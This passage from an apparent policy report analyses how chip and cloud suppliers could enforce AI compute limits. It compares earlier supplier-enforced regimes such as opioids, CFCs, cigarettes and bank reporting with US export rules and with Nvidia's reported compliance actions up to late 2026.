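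Political opposition also mattered. EU Reporter's *MEPs oppose renewing EU anti-smuggling deals with tobacco firms* describes the European Parliament's objections, including concern about the industry's annual payments. The Commission acknowledged criticism that the agreements brought officials too close to tobacco companies, which were then challenging EU tobacco law in court.

Similar agreements with British American Tobacco and Imperial Tobacco continue until 2030. The European Court of Auditors' *Combating the illicit trade in tobacco in the EU* (2026) found that OLAF had never issued a notice of non-compliance under either. Nobody had assessed the agreements' effect, and the auditors concluded that their usefulness "has not been clearly demonstrated". Both companies told the auditors the arrangement was out of date. The report also describes the growth of illegal cigarette factories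 inside the EU, which agreements with lawful manufacturers can do little to stop.

Chip smuggling could shift in the same way. If Nvidia prevented its products from reaching forbidden buyers, those buyers could turn to chips from companies outside the agreement. Nvidia would have complied, but unlawful computing would fall by much less than the smuggling of Nvidia chips. Switching would take longer than with cigarettes, because advanced chips are far harder to make.

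### Payment on seizure for chips

Liability for seized goods could work better for chips than for cigarettes in one respect. Each chip can carry a serial number and a secret key, so a designer could not easily avoid payment by claiming that a seized chip was counterfeit. The designer's records would also identify the first buyer.

But the state has to find the chips. If investigators found 1% of diverted chips, the supplier would have to pay 100 times its profit on each one found to offset the gain. In the earlier example of 1,000 servers, the supplier gained 70% of the order's price if it had no other buyer, and 7% if another buyer would take all the servers at a discount. The payment for each server found would have to be 70 times its price in the first case and seven times in the second. The cigarette agreement set the payment equal to the tax, or five times the tax above the baseline.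 US authorities also cannot seize chips inside China, so the law would have to accept other proof, such as a photograph of the serial number or a signed response from the chip.

This could discourage the designer from helping investigators. If a location check found a missing chip, the designer would have to pay, so it would have reason to make the check less precise. Charging the designer much less for missing chips it reports itself would reduce this problem. Philip Morris did give investigators useful leads, but many concerned counterfeiters, whom it had commercial reasons to stop.

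### Banks and suspicious-activity reports

A bank earns fees and gains deposits from a money launderer as it does from any other customer. Since 1996, US banks have had to file a suspicious-activity report on transactions of $5,000 or more that they suspect involve crime, without telling the customer. Filings rose from about 81,000 in 1997 to 4.6 million in the 2023 fiscal year, according to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime bureau. The later figure includes reports from casinos, money-transfer companies and others that did not have to file them in 1997, so banks account for only part of the growth.

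Authorities appear to investigate few of the reports individually. The Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, surveyed 19 large US banks, which had reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed 640,000 reports. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on 4% of reports. Europol found in 2017 that European authorities investigated about 10% of the reports they received. The Bank Policy Institute wants lighter reporting duties, so it has a reason to stress waste. Investigators can also search stored reports years later, and follow-up rates do not count those searches.

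The growth is consistent with Takáts's model, in which banks that fear fines report too much. But the model also predicts that banks will monitor carefully up to the point where they start to over-report. In practice, some banks filed many reports while failing to monitor most of their business. TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 to violating US anti-money-laundering law. According to the Justice Department, it had left 92% of its transaction volume, worth about $18.3 trillion, outside its automatic monitoring between 2018 and 2024, while managers tried to keep its compliance budget flat. Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts.

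TD agreed to pay about $3.1 billion, close to 40% of its worldwide profit in 2023. A US regulator also barred TD's American retail banks from growing beyond $434 billion in assets. This cap may be the more useful precedent for a compute quota. It restricted TD's future business without closing any lawful customer's account, so a regulator could plausibly use it against a company too important to shut down. The equivalent for a cloud provider would be a ban on adding AI chips until it fixed its controls.

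Lawful customers lost accounts as well. GAO surveyed banks along the US border with Mexico and estimated that 80% of them had closed accounts between 2014 and 2016 because of money-laundering risk. Some of those customers may have been criminals, but the banks did not have to prove it. Legitimate businesses that handled a lot of cash or traded across the border found it harder to get accounts. Cloud providers that feared high fines could refuse lawful customers in the same way.

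### The four regimes compared

Bank reporting involves no quota and therefore no quota rent, but it is the closest case to a cloud provider's position because a bank also sells a continuing service and can see its customers' activity.

| | Opioids | CFCs | Cigarettes | Banks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Number of suppliers** | About 1,400 makers and distributors; three dominate distribution | Five US producers | Four companies with over 80% of legal EU sales | Thousands |
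| **Traceability** | Records of shipments to each pharmacy, but no distributor saw them all | Easy at the factory, hard after sale | Codes on cases and some packs, usually only to the first buyer | Full account records within one bank |
| **Largest penalty or charge described above** | $21 billion over 18 years | Tax of $5.35 per pound in 1995 | About $1 billion fixed, plus €68.2 million for seizures | $3.1 billion and a limit on growth |
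| **Independent data** | DEA shipment records, often late | Measurements of the atmosphere | Seizures; market estimates mostly from industry | Very little |
| **Who kept the scarcity profit** | Mainly illegal resellers, since the quota was generous | The state, mostly, and smugglers | Smugglers, who avoided the tax | No quota |

The CFC limits were the most successful, but opioid distributors and banks paid the largest penalties, mostly after years of violations, so the size of the penalty does not explain which regime worked best. The CFC regime combined few producers, independent measurements, a tax on windfall profits and a substitute that the same companies could sell. One such success is not enough evidence to tell which of these mattered most.

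A cap on total chip sales would share the first advantage and could include the tax. A cap on training runs would depend on cloud providers, who have only a partial view of each customer, as the opioid distributors did.

The regulators' effort was weak in at least two of the cases. The DEA lost the reports it had required companies to file. OLAF assigned two full-time staff to all four cigarette agreements, and the Commission admitted it had underinvested in auditing Philip Morris, which had factories and distribution channels in more than 100 countries. Those cases did not fully test the rules or the suppliers' incentives, because the companies had little reason to expect anyone to check.

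## Legal texts: compute limits that suppliers have been told to apply

The United States has written several limits on quantities of computing power into its export rules and told suppliers to apply them. These limits show which quantities officials thought a supplier could count, though none is a general compute quota. Two earlier proposals, one federal and one Californian, would have made cloud providers check and report on large customers without limiting how much computing power those customers could use.

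| Measure | Quantity | Supplier's task | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed federal cloud rule, January 2024 | No compute figure | Identify foreign customers and report their large training runs | No final rule appears to exist |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Enough compute to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Check large customers and be able to shut down their computing | Vetoed in September 2024 |
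| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | 26.9 million TPP a year per recipient; 790 million TPP per country | Count sales or obtain a licence | Never enforced; rescinded in November 2026 |
| H200 policy, January 2026 | Sales to China of up to half of US sales | Certify the figures and have the chips tested | In force |
| Remote Access Rule, November 2026 | 12 million TPP at one data centre or a linked group | Check the data centre's customers | In force since 19 November |

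### Customer checks that never took effect

The Commerce Department based its January 2024 proposal on Executive Order 14110 and a 2021 order about foreign cyberattacks. According to *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* (Welch, 2024), the proposal would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and make foreign resellers do the same. Providers would also have had 15 days to report a foreign customer's training run if it could produce a model useful for cyberattacks. Egan and Heim had suggested something similar a few months earlier.

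Providers would have struggled to apply the proposal because it defined the models by their abilities and by having "at least tens of billions of parameters", without a figure for compute. A provider can work out a customer's chip-hours from its invoices, but not how many parameters the customer's model has. Commerce could also have ordered providers to restrict a customer, or every customer in a country, but providers would have had up to 180 days to comply, enough time for a customer to finish a 100-day training run.

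In January 2025, before Commerce had issued a final rule, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, removing the basis for the training reports. The customer checks had a separate basis in the 2021 order, but Commerce appears not to have issued a final rule on them either.

Under SB 1047, the operator of a computing cluster would have had to identify any customer that rented enough compute to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. The operator would also have needed to be able to shut down that customer's computing promptly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that its focus on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. SB 53, which California enacted a year later, puts duties on developers and has no equivalent requirements for cloud providers.

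### The AI Diffusion Rule

US export rules measure a chip's capacity by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of each operation in bits. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 15,832. With 8-bit numbers, the speed doubles and the length halves, so the TPP is the same. TPP therefore avoids the problem of counting operations at different precisions, but it measures only a chip's peak capacity, not how much of it is used.

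BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with easier terms for 18 close allies. For most other countries outside the existing embargoes, it set limits of three kinds:

- **Purchases by one recipient.** A company could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s.
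- **Imports by one country.** The default allocation was 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.
- **Location of a cloud operator's chips.** Approved operators from the United States and its close allies had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in those countries, and no more than 7% in any other single country.

A seller could count its own shipments to a recipient but not those of its competitors. Even a company that stayed within the annual limit could build up about 5,100 H100s in three years. BIS could have counted the country allocations itself as it granted licences, but for the location figures it would have depended on cloud operators to count their own chips. An operator could also raise its limit abroad by building more at home. An operator with one million chips could put 70,000 in Malaysia, for example, and doubling its total would raise that to 140,000.

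No one knows how well suppliers would have applied these limits. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS told its officers not to enforce the rule, which it planned to withdraw formally. BIS withdrew it in November 2026, in the same document that created the Remote Access Rule.

### H200 sales to China

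The H200 policy comes closest to a quota that a chip seller administers. President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, and BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms in January. BIS previously presumed that it would refuse licences for such sales, but it now reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed, if the exporter certifies that it meets a list of conditions.

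One condition caps the total TPP of a product exported to China and Macau at half the total TPP of that product shipped to customers in the United States since it went on sale. If American customers had received one million H200s (an invented figure), exporters could send up to 500,000 to China. That would be about 7.9 billion TPP, ten times the AI Diffusion Rule's default allocation for a whole country. The policy sets no separate limit for each Chinese buyer, so one developer could receive a large share if BIS granted the licences.

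The exporter supplies the sales figures and has reason to overstate its American sales, because every two chips sold in the United States allow one more to go to China. BIS can check exports against customs filings, but domestic sales have no such filings, so it would have to audit the exporter's accounts or ask the American customers. If a server maker applied for the licence, it might have to get the totals from the chip designer.

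The exporter must also certify that its sales to China will not delay any American customer's order for its advanced chips beyond normal lead times, or take up foundry capacity needed for American users. Again, the exporter knows far more than BIS about its orders and foundry bookings.

BIS does require an independent test of every shipment. A laboratory based in the United States, with no financial stake in any party to the sale, must confirm that the chips match the performance stated in the application. It may test a sample it chooses. The exporter selects the laboratory and presumably pays it, as factories did with auditors under Gujarat's old system, though BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time. But the laboratory measures how powerful each chip is, so its certificate would not show that the exporter had sold too many.

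BIS says it will routinely confirm the certifications by whatever methods it thinks appropriate. It expected only about 100 additional licence applications a year, so a detailed audit of each large application seems feasible.

The buyer must describe how it will keep military users and other prohibited parties from renting the chips, and the exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users from China and seven other places. BIS can demand this because the exporter needs a licence. Before November 2026, it was much less clear what BIS could demand of a data centre in a country where chips needed no licence.

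### The 12 million TPP threshold

Since 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a company based in China, wherever the chips are going. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, a legal analysis from 2026, reports that BIS reaffirmed in May that this rule covers Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. But Chinese companies could apparently still rent such chips abroad, a gap that Egan and Heim had described.

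BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Remote Access Rule, requires a supplier to get a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that they will go to a foreign data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to covered companies. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, Macau, Russia, Iran or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS will judge applications case by case, so the threshold is not an absolute limit.

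National Law Review (2026) calculates that 758 H100s or 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s would exceed 12 million TPP. At the international price given earlier of about $600,000 for an eight-chip server, the B300s would cost around $17 million. In May 2025, BIS told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. Measured in H100s, that is about 13 times the new threshold, which therefore covers many more customers.

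The threshold applies to the combined capacity of "linked data centres". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that these are sites networked to share resources and workloads as a single whole, including through digital links. An operator therefore can't avoid the threshold by putting 400 H100s in each of two connected buildings.

Lawyers describe the count differently. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to the access that covered companies receive at a data centre, which suggests adding the companies' access together. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to the amount provided to one such company and advises operators to keep a total for each customer group. If three unrelated Chinese companies each rented 300 H100s at one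 site, the site would be over the threshold on the first reading and well under it on the second. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could settle the question in a final rule.

### Checking the customer's customers

Suppose a server maker receives an order from a data centre in Germany. The rule works roughly as follows:

1. The server maker asks the data centre for the results of its customer checks, including whether anyone in a covered country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer.
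2. If the answers show that covered companies will have more than 12 million TPP, the server maker must obtain a licence before shipping.
3. If the data centre refuses to answer, or cannot, BIS presumes that the server maker knows of a prohibited use. It must resolve the doubt or obtain a licence.
4. If the answers are satisfactory, the server maker can ship. It must tell the data centre in writing that a later change to a prohibited use will need BIS's authorisation.
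5. If the data centre later provides more than 12 million TPP to covered companies, whoever owns or operates it must apply for a licence, even if it had no part in the original import.

The presumption in step 3 removes much of the protection a seller could otherwise gain by asking no questions. US export law also treats being aware that something is highly probable as knowing it, so a seller cannot safely ignore obvious warning signs.

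The presumption is much less useful against false answers. A data centre operator that wants both the chips and a Chinese customer's rent can hand over records that list a shell company in Singapore instead. The seller then has its documents and a strong commercial reason to accept them. Exposing the shell company would take an audit or a comparison with other suppliers' records, and the rule creates no shared register of customers.

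The checks extend beyond the companies that rent the chips. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS also counts access by a customer from elsewhere that trains models for a covered company or provides models to one. A chip seller in California may therefore need to know whom a French developer works for, although the developer has no contract with the seller and may consider the information confidential.

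Katten recommends that data centres' contracts include the right to audit customers and to suspend or terminate their service, and that lenders make compliance a condition of their loans. Lenders that would otherwise have objected to these rights may now want them, because a neocloud that cannot buy new chips is a poor credit risk.

### Why a capacity limit is not a training quota

The rule limits how much computing power covered customers can use at one time. It does not limit how long they use it. At 40% of a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, 758 H100s running for a year (31.5 million seconds) would perform about 10²⁵ FLOP:

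758 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 31.5 million ≈ 9.6 × 10²⁴

This is roughly the EU AI Act's threshold. The table shows how long the same chips would take to reach the proposed caps and legal thresholds.

| Total training compute (FLOP) | Time needed by 758 H100s |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 38 days |
| 10²⁵ | just over 1 year |
| 10²⁶ | about 10 years |
| 10²⁷ | about 105 years |

The threshold is far too loose to enforce a low training cap, but it works almost like a ban on runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, because no developer would wait ten years for a model.

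The threshold can also treat similar amounts of computing differently. A Chinese company that rented 7,500 H100s for 30 days would use about 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and its provider would need a licence. If the company rented 750 H100s for a year instead, it would use about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP without reaching the threshold.

A developer could also rent from several providers. Ten unconnected data centres with 750 H100s each would stay under the threshold, but together they could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in just over a year. If all ten worked on a single training run, they might count as linked, but each operator would have to know about the other nine.

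BIS would catch some of these cases with another test, because it interprets the 2023 licence requirement as covering any data centre where a covered company is the main remote user, with more than half of the computing power. A site with 1,000 H100s that rented 750 of them to a Chinese company would therefore need a licence, even though the rented chips total less than 12 million TPP. If the site had 2,000 H100s, the same rental would not require a licence.

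The rule also does not restrict most AI developers. An American or European developer can rent any amount of computing power, provided it does not train models for covered companies or supply them with models. National Law Review adds that the text does not apply to data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have never been exported. A Chinese company could rent 10,000 H100s in Texas without crossing this threshold, though other US restrictions might apply. The abandoned 2024 proposal would at least have required American providers to identify such a customer.

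### Licences for five countries

The Remote Access Rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use, because BIS considers the risk of smuggling from these countries too high. If the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, the exporter does not need a licence but must report each transaction by the first business day of the following month. The report includes the parties and their parents, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the destination, according to a second article in the National Law Review (2026).

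BIS could use these reports for a quota on holdings by adding up the TPP that each American company has bought in each country. But the reports cover only American recipients in five countries, and they record deliveries but not what happens to the chips afterwards.

The exemption also gives American cloud providers an advantage over local neoclouds, which have to wait for a licence and may not get one. American providers therefore have a commercial reason to support this part of the rule. They are not exempt from the data-centre threshold, which, as WilmerHale points out, also applies to foreign sites run by American companies.

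At the top of the supply chain, foundries must presume that an advanced chip is meant for data centres unless they can show otherwise. BIS has narrowed the ways they can do so when the chip's designer comes from a high-risk country. A foundry can apply this test without knowing who will eventually use the chips, but the test concerns the designer and the type of chip and sets no limit on the number of chips.

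### The 90-day deadline and the exception for recommendations

Some data centres were already providing more than 12 million TPP to covered companies when BIS published the rule. They have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", which presumably means BIS would stop them from buying more American chips.

This threat would work best against a growing neocloud that needs each new generation of chips. A data centre that has just filled its building with chips could keep its Chinese customers and ignore the threat for several years, unless BIS could also fine it. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition these licences would lift, so it is unclear what a data centre would violate by keeping those customers.

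The rule exempts computing that serves only a "commercial recommender system", such as software that suggests products in an online shop or videos on social media. Systems that generate new text, images or software do not qualify, and the supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. A provider that respects its customer's confidentiality may be unable to tell which kind of system the customer is running. Recommender systems also run on AI chips, and a customer could use the same cluster for recommendations by day and for training a language model at night.

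Katten found that the rule's text exempts recommender systems, but BIS's introduction to it suggests that operators already serving them may continue for only 90 days without a licence. Katten advises companies to ask BIS before relying on the exemption.

### BIS's disputed authority

For years BIS held that renting out computing power was outside its rules. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to a 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. BIS reasoned that a cloud provider exports nothing because it sends the customer no goods, software or technology.

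BIS now says that its 2023 rule has always covered exports on behalf of a Chinese company that is the main remote user of a data centre, and it urges companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable". A supplier that relied on the earlier opinions must decide whether to report conduct it had good reason to think was lawful. Reporting may lead to penalties, but BIS may treat silence as concealment.

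WilmerHale also doubts whether the 2018 export-control statute gives BIS authority for every part of the new rule. BIS had supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government.

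The legal risk is probably smaller for the duties on chip sellers. BIS has long restricted exports based on how the buyer will use them, and a duty on sellers who know their chips will serve a Chinese company fits that pattern. It is harder to argue that a data centre transfers chips when it accepts a new customer, because the chips never leave their racks. If a court rejected that argument, BIS could still stop new chips from reaching the data centre but would have little control over those already installed.

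Frequent changes in the rules may also weaken compliance. Export law exempts BIS from the usual requirement to consult the public before it issues a rule. Between January 2025 and November 2026, BIS issued a worldwide licensing system, stopped enforcing it, relaxed restrictions on sales to China and then restricted remote access. A supplier has reason to wait and see whether a limit lasts before spending money on counting its customers' TPP.

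### Bills before Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clearer authority over cloud access. Li reports in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* that the House of Representatives passed it by an overwhelming majority in January 2026, but WilmerHale reported in mid-November that it had not become law. The Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported chips, does not appear to have become law either. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

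Neither bill would create a compute quota. The first could give BIS a firmer basis for limiting how much computing power foreign customers rent, and the second would help it find missing chips. A quota on American developers would need a different statute, because the export-control law covers exports, re-exports and transfers abroad, not an American company's purchase of chips for a data centre in Ohio.

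## Observed conduct: how chip and cloud suppliers have applied export limits

Most public evidence about how suppliers apply limits on AI chips comes from US export controls on China, but it is uneven. The criminal charges described here are still allegations, and many details of Nvidia's policies come from unnamed sources cited by the Financial Times or CNBC. Suppliers that turn down suspicious orders also rarely make the news.

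### The servers sold to a Thai company

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged people associated with the server maker Super Micro, including its co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, citing a Bloomberg report, says they allegedly sold about $2.5 billion of AI servers to OBON, a company in Bangkok. OBON was supposedly building AI infrastructure in Thailand, but the servers allegedly went to buyers in China.

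US officials think Nvidia should have noticed that OBON had nowhere to put the servers. The servers would have needed about 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and Thailand's operating AI data centres totalled only a few hundred megawatts. A seller could make this comparison with its own sales records and some local knowledge. The Philip Morris agreement required a similar check for cigarettes.

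Nvidia rejects the criticism. A spokesperson said that when a young company in a friendly country plans to expand, the United States should see "an opportunity for America" and not a warning sign. The company also said its servers help start-ups raise money and secure data-centre space. It says it has obeyed the rules, and Engadget notes that nobody has accused it of helping smugglers.

Nvidia's reply has some merit. If a start-up needs chips to obtain a building, requiring the building first would exclude honest newcomers. But a seller could deliver the servers in batches and, before shipping the second, ask for proof that the first was running. This would delay honest start-ups a little but limit how many servers a buyer could divert before anyone noticed.

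On-site checks allegedly failed too. Tom's Hardware reports that the genuine servers went to China after inspections, and Engadget reports that the accused deceived compliance officers. If the charges are true, senior people at a supplier were working against its own controls. A fine on the company might then do little to deter the people who arranged the sale, as suggested in the discussion of sales commissions.

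In autumn 2026 federal authorities arrested Greg Lui and charged him with smuggling servers containing $300 million of AI chips to China. Engadget identifies a specific missed check only in the OBON case. But Daniel Remler, a former head of AI policy at the State Department, said he had never had a straight answer about how Southeast Asia could use so many chips without serving customers in China. Bloomberg reported that operators in western China were building data centres for 115,000 restricted Nvidia processors. Its sources said US officials now think smugglers have brought in more than that.

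### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, was an official Nvidia partner and a very large customer. Tom's Hardware reports that C4ADS, a non-profit research group, linked Megaspeed to $4.6 billion of hardware purchases. Egan and Heim expected suppliers to know customers of this size well.

The US government says it found the problem itself. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) carries a Reuters account of a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments, which gives this sequence:

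- **2024:** Commerce's own monitoring finds suspicious activity, and Commerce opens an investigation.
- **May 2025:** Commerce asks Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- **June 2025:** Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. US agents and Singaporean officials inspect Megaspeed and interview its chief executive, Alice Huang.
- **After the inspection:** The Justice Department takes the lead in a criminal investigation.

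The sequence suggests that Nvidia acted because the government asked about Megaspeed, though it does not show what Nvidia already suspected. Nobody has established that Megaspeed diverted any chips. Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* reports that the authorities had disclosed no charges by mid-November 2026. Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had made false declarations about server purchases, but they warned her for giving inaccurate information about her role. Their investigations into the company and six other people continue.

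Both companies defend their record by pointing to counts of the chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who is not related to Alice Huang, said Nvidia had studied Megaspeed's deployments of its chips and "counted every one". Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that Megaspeed has also hired an American law firm to lead what it calls a "comprehensive census" of its chips. Because Megaspeed chose and pays the law firm, the firm is in the same position as the auditors under Gujarat's old system. Even an accurate count would show only that the chips were still there, not who was renting them.

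Nvidia acted faster than the government once it had a reason to. It stopped selling to Megaspeed about 17 months before the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, a US blacklist of organisations that need a licence to buy American technology. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that Commerce based the listing on a "significant risk" of diversion and did not say that any diversion occurred. A supplier can refuse a customer on suspicion without preparing a legal case. A quota could use that speed, but honest customers would then need a way to challenge a refusal.

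### Nvidia's approved customers and partners

In July 2026 the Financial Times, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, reported that Nvidia had drawn up a list of approved buyers in Asia that left out more than half of its previous customers there (relayed in Constantin 2026, *Nvidia builds a white list*). Nvidia increased its checks in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan, and excluded companies could reapply after making changes. *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* (Morales 2026) adds that Nvidia sent inspectors and called customers to check that their businesses were genuine.

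Such checks might have raised questions about OBON. But the reports do not give the excluded customers' share of sales. If those customers were mostly small resellers, Nvidia could have removed half its customers and kept nearly all of its Asian revenue.

Nvidia also began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to join Fleet Intelligence, its chip-monitoring service, if they wanted to become official partners. In return for the data, partners receive Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to its chips. This offer would be much less appealing if chips became plentiful. Tom's Hardware first reported that Nvidia had not made clear whether existing partners must also join, but later reported, in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*, that they must join to keep their status.

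The later article also describes a new committee that will oversee Nvidia's export compliance and work with outside experts in law and national security. Such a committee could give compliance staff more authority over sales staff, but nothing public yet shows whether it has changed a decision on a large order.

### The 51% rule as a private quota

On 3 November 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told cloud companies to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers. This is the closest known case of a chip supplier imposing a quota on its own initiative, though the evidence is thin. The Standard reports that Nvidia issued no written notice and that Reuters could not immediately verify the story. Customers heard about the rule from Nvidia's sales and regional teams.

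Later reporting gives it some support. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, relays CNBC's account that Nvidia had said it would not sell to customers that rented more than half of their chips to Chinese companies. In a comment quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers*, Nvidia neither stated the rule nor denied it, but said that US policy "encourages" cloud providers to build on American infrastructure and accept business from "everywhere they can".

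The accounts also disagree on what the 51% measures. The Standard refers to services, CNBC to chips, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, to revenue. In an invented example, a cloud company that rented 45% of its chips to Chinese customers at a price 30% above what others paid would comply on a count of chips but not on revenue, because Chinese customers would provide 52% of its revenue. Without a written rule, the company or the salesperson seeking its next order could choose whichever measure suited them.

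Requiring a cloud company to rent at least 51% of its chips to non-Chinese customers does not limit how many it can rent to Chinese customers. Suppose a company rents 6,000 chips to Chinese customers and 4,000 to others. It could comply by cutting the Chinese customers' share to about 3,840 chips, or by keeping all 6,000 and renting about 2,250 more to other customers. It would probably buy the additional chips from Nvidia, so complying this way would increase Nvidia's sales. One foreign cloud provider still told Udinmwen's source that the rule would "definitely hurt business", presumably because the provider could not easily find more non-Chinese customers.

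Tom's Hardware reports that the rule applies worldwide, but only to new and future contracts. A company with 10,000 chips already leased to Chinese customers could add 2,000 chips, rent 980 of them to Chinese customers and comply, although Chinese customers would then be using 91.5% of its chips. The existing leases would have to expire before the rule could bring that share down to half.

The 51% figure may come from BIS's existing test for data centres where a Chinese company uses more than half of the computing power. A cloud company that kept its Chinese customers' combined share below half at every site would avoid that test, but it could still break the Remote Access Rule. If BIS counts all Chinese customers together, the company could exceed the 12 million TPP threshold by renting them 49% of a site with more than about 1,550 H100s. At a site with 10,000 H100s, a 49% share would be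 more than six times the threshold.

The 51% rule lacks almost all the features described in earlier sections as necessary for a legal quota. Nvidia has not published a definition of a Chinese customer, a counting method, an audit procedure or a right of appeal. Its only known sanction is to refuse future chips. That could be a severe penalty for a growing neocloud, but the Nvidia sales staff who communicated the rule would lose the order if the company enforced it.

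### Halted shipments and refused customers

Suppliers became much stricter after BIS announced the Remote Access Rule on 16 November. On 26 November the Financial Times, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, reported that Nvidia had stopped its manufacturing partners from shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia (carried by CNA as *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*). Dell and Super Micro had told buyers in the four countries that Nvidia would not allow their orders to ship.

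Much of this halt was probably just compliance. Shipments to local companies in these countries now needed a licence, and cloud companies did not know how to get one. An executive at one of them told the Financial Times there was "no guidance on execution" while the 90-day deadline for existing services was running.

The halt may also have delayed computing power for American developers. Indian Defense News' *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026) names Firmus Grid, a neocloud in which Nvidia has invested. Firmus Grid plans two data centres in Malaysia to support OpenAI and has agreed to rent capacity in the region to Meta. Nvidia's stake apparently did not protect Firmus Grid from the halt, but this is weak evidence against the prediction that suppliers favour companies they partly own, because the licence requirement left Nvidia with few choices.

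Nvidia's halt on server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries may be short. Diario TI's *NVIDIA suspende envíos de servidores a cuatro países del sudeste asiático*, from around the start of December, cites a Wall Street Journal report that shipments should resume once Nvidia has tightened its checks on partners in the region, but gives no date.

Companies that sell Nvidia's chips went further than the law required. CNBC's two sources said that sellers had told neoclouds they would supply no chips if any of them would be rented to a Chinese company. A small Chinese company that wanted to rent 20 chips, far below the rule's threshold, could therefore lose its provider even though the rental was probably lawful.

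Gatekeeper liability theory predicts this kind of refusal. A seller that allows no Chinese customers does not have to work out how BIS would add up their capacity, though it still has to identify its customers.

Lenders also reacted. Aolani, a Singapore-based cloud company, had planned to lease advanced computing power to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Before anyone had established a violation, some bankers who had agreed to finance the project stopped issuing about $500 million in credit, according to the Financial Times' sources, who also said ByteDance might drop the deal.

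### What happened to the unsold chips

If chips are scarce, a supplier that refuses one customer should soon find another. The market after 16 November is an early test of this. Stan (2026), in *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, relays CNBC's report that sellers were offering thousands of B300 chips to new buyers. Jack Duhamel, president of the trading platform GPU Mart, said the surge came directly from the rule. Two other people said the chips had been meant for data centres that rent to Chinese companies.

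Data centres in Asia also tried to rent their spare capacity to American customers. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*, a Bloomberg report, gives figures from Liquid Compute, a start-up that tracks more than 200 data-centre companies:

| Date | Price of one B300 for one hour |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | $4.55 |
| End of October 2026 | $7.72 |
| 24 November 2026 | $7.19 |

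The price fell by 7% in less than four weeks. A cloud company that replaced a Chinese customer at the lower price would lose 53 cents per chip-hour, or about $4,600 per chip over a year. That is a small loss, since the new price was still 58% higher than a year earlier. In the earlier example of 1,000 servers, refusing was worthwhile for a seller that had to accept a 7% discount, even if the chance of detection was only 3.5%.

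The rule may not have caused all of the fall. Prices had already dropped during October, and more than two weeks of the period came before the announcement. Asking prices also do not show how many of the displaced chips were rented. If many were still idle in early 2027, the cost of refusing Chinese customers would be much higher than the rental price suggests.

### Cloud providers that cut off customers

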